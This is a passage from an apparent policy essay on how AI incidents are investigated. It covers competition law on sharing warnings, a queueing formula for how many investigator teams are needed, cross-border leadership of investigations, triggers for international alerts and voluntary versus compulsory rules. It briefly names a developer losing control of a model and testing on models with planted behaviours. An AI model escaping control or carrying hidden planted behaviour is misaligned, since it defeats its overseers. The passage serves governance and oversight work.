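*Competition law* stops rivals from agreeing to restrict competition. Warning other developers about a faulty test is unlikely to cause legal problems. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. An agreement among rivals to delay their next models after an incident would be much riskier. The simplest protection is to send warnings through an independent body, keep prices and release dates out of them, and leave decisions about delaying products to each company or a government. The rule about pausing similar tests should cover only tests,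 and competition lawyers should approve its wording in advance.

Rivalry makes companies reluctant to reveal failures even when the law allows it, because a competitor might leak the story or cite it to customers. A warning can describe the conditions to check without naming the developer, though people in a small industry would often guess who it was. Rivals can also help without seeing the evidence, by running a standard simulation on their own models and sending the results to the investigators.

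*Qualified investigators are scarce.* All three organisations turned to METR after the summer's incidents, and its OpenAI investigation overlapped by two weeks with its assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

A formula that engineers developed for telephone exchanges gives a rough idea of how many teams are needed. Suppose each investigation occupies one team, and a team can't take on a second. Let c be the number of teams, and a the average number of investigations that would be under way if there were always enough teams. The share of incidents that find every team busy is:

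(aᶜ/c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

If there were four serious incidents a year and each took ten weeks to investigate (both figures are invented), a would be 40/52, or about 0.77. One team would then miss 43% of incidents, two would miss 14%, and three would miss 4%. The formula assumes that incidents happen independently. The incidents in July 2026 came to light within days of one another, partly because one disclosure prompted another, so three teams would probably be too few.

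Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting small organisations form consortia. Universities and safety institutes could also lend staff for a few weeks, as long as those people have trained together.

*A safety institute may have an incident of its own.* It should then supply facts but have no say in the conclusions. An institute in another country would be a more independent reviewer than METR, which AISI helps to fund. Two institutes could agree now to investigate each other's incidents. They might go easy on each other, so the agreement should require them to publish their terms and any disagreements.

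Academics often lack security clearance, and few can leave their teaching for two months. But they can do some of the most valuable work without seeing anything secret. Before an incident, they can criticise the study design and test the methods on models with planted behaviours. Afterwards, they can rerun a public simulation and check the statistics. A few academics with clearance could work on the full records. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI systems to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though someone with access should check a sample of the summaries.

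In *cross-border incidents*, it may be unclear which country should lead the investigation. In aviation, the country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered or operated can send representatives. An AI incident may not have a clear location. The developer could be in California, the server in Ireland and the victim in Japan. The country with legal authority over the developer should probably lead, because it can secure the evidence fastest. But it may also want to protect a leading domestic company, so the victims' countries should have representatives with access to the evidence.

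The organisers also need a rule for deciding whether to involve other countries. Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* They would alert other countries immediately when someone steals a model's weights, when a developer loses control of a model, or when a model helps with weapons of mass destruction. In other cases, they consider how severe the incident is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether containing it requires cooperation. Near-misses can also justify an alert if they reveal a weakness that other developers may share.

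They compared these criteria with EU law and SB 53 and found three weaknesses. Some triggers require confirmed harm, which the developer may never see. Others cover only single incidents, so damage that builds up over many small ones never triggers them. Some depend on legal questions that staff can't answer under pressure, such as whether an event infringed fundamental-rights law. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes in advance and testing them on real incidents.

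### Voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary agreements are quicker to set up and easier to change. OpenAI settled terms with METR and Redwood eight days after admitting its role, while California's law can punish only failures to meet duties that legislators wrote in 2025. Companies may also be more candid with people they have invited. METR got deeper access at Anthropic than any American law requires. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. This is plausible, though the Forum's members have an interest in avoiding regulation.

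Some companies also prepare voluntarily. In a Future of Life Institute survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it had a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and that it had run at least one live emergency drill in the previous year. OpenAI reported having response leads and on-call staff. These self-reported measures concern stopping an incident more than investigating it.

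The case for compulsion is that the companies most in need of investigation may be the least likely to volunteer. The same comparison, whose latest entries date from October 2025, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A developer that signs an agreement takes on costs and embarrassment that its rivals avoid. A law that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. The AI Office's experience in October also suggests that when disclosure is voluntary, even cooperating companies can disclose less than an investigator needs.

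Legal requirements need penalties large enough to influence developers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York will be able to fine one up to $3 million for a repeat violation. In the EU, the maximum fine can reach 3% of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. A developer worried about a damaging investigation might pay the American fines rather than comply.

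Developers can also combine the two approaches under existing law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents and use outside assessors, and the state can fine them for violating it. If a developer included a dormant protocol in that framework, its voluntary promise would become legally binding. The developer could still remove the protocol, even during an incident, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

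The law should require companies to preserve evidence, report promptly and admit a qualified outsider, because these are the matters on which a company's interests conflict most with an investigator's. Voluntary agreements are better for the details that change with each generation of models, such as search rules, simulations and computing budgets. Developers and investigators shouldn't wait for legislation to write these agreements, because a new agency would need them on its first day.
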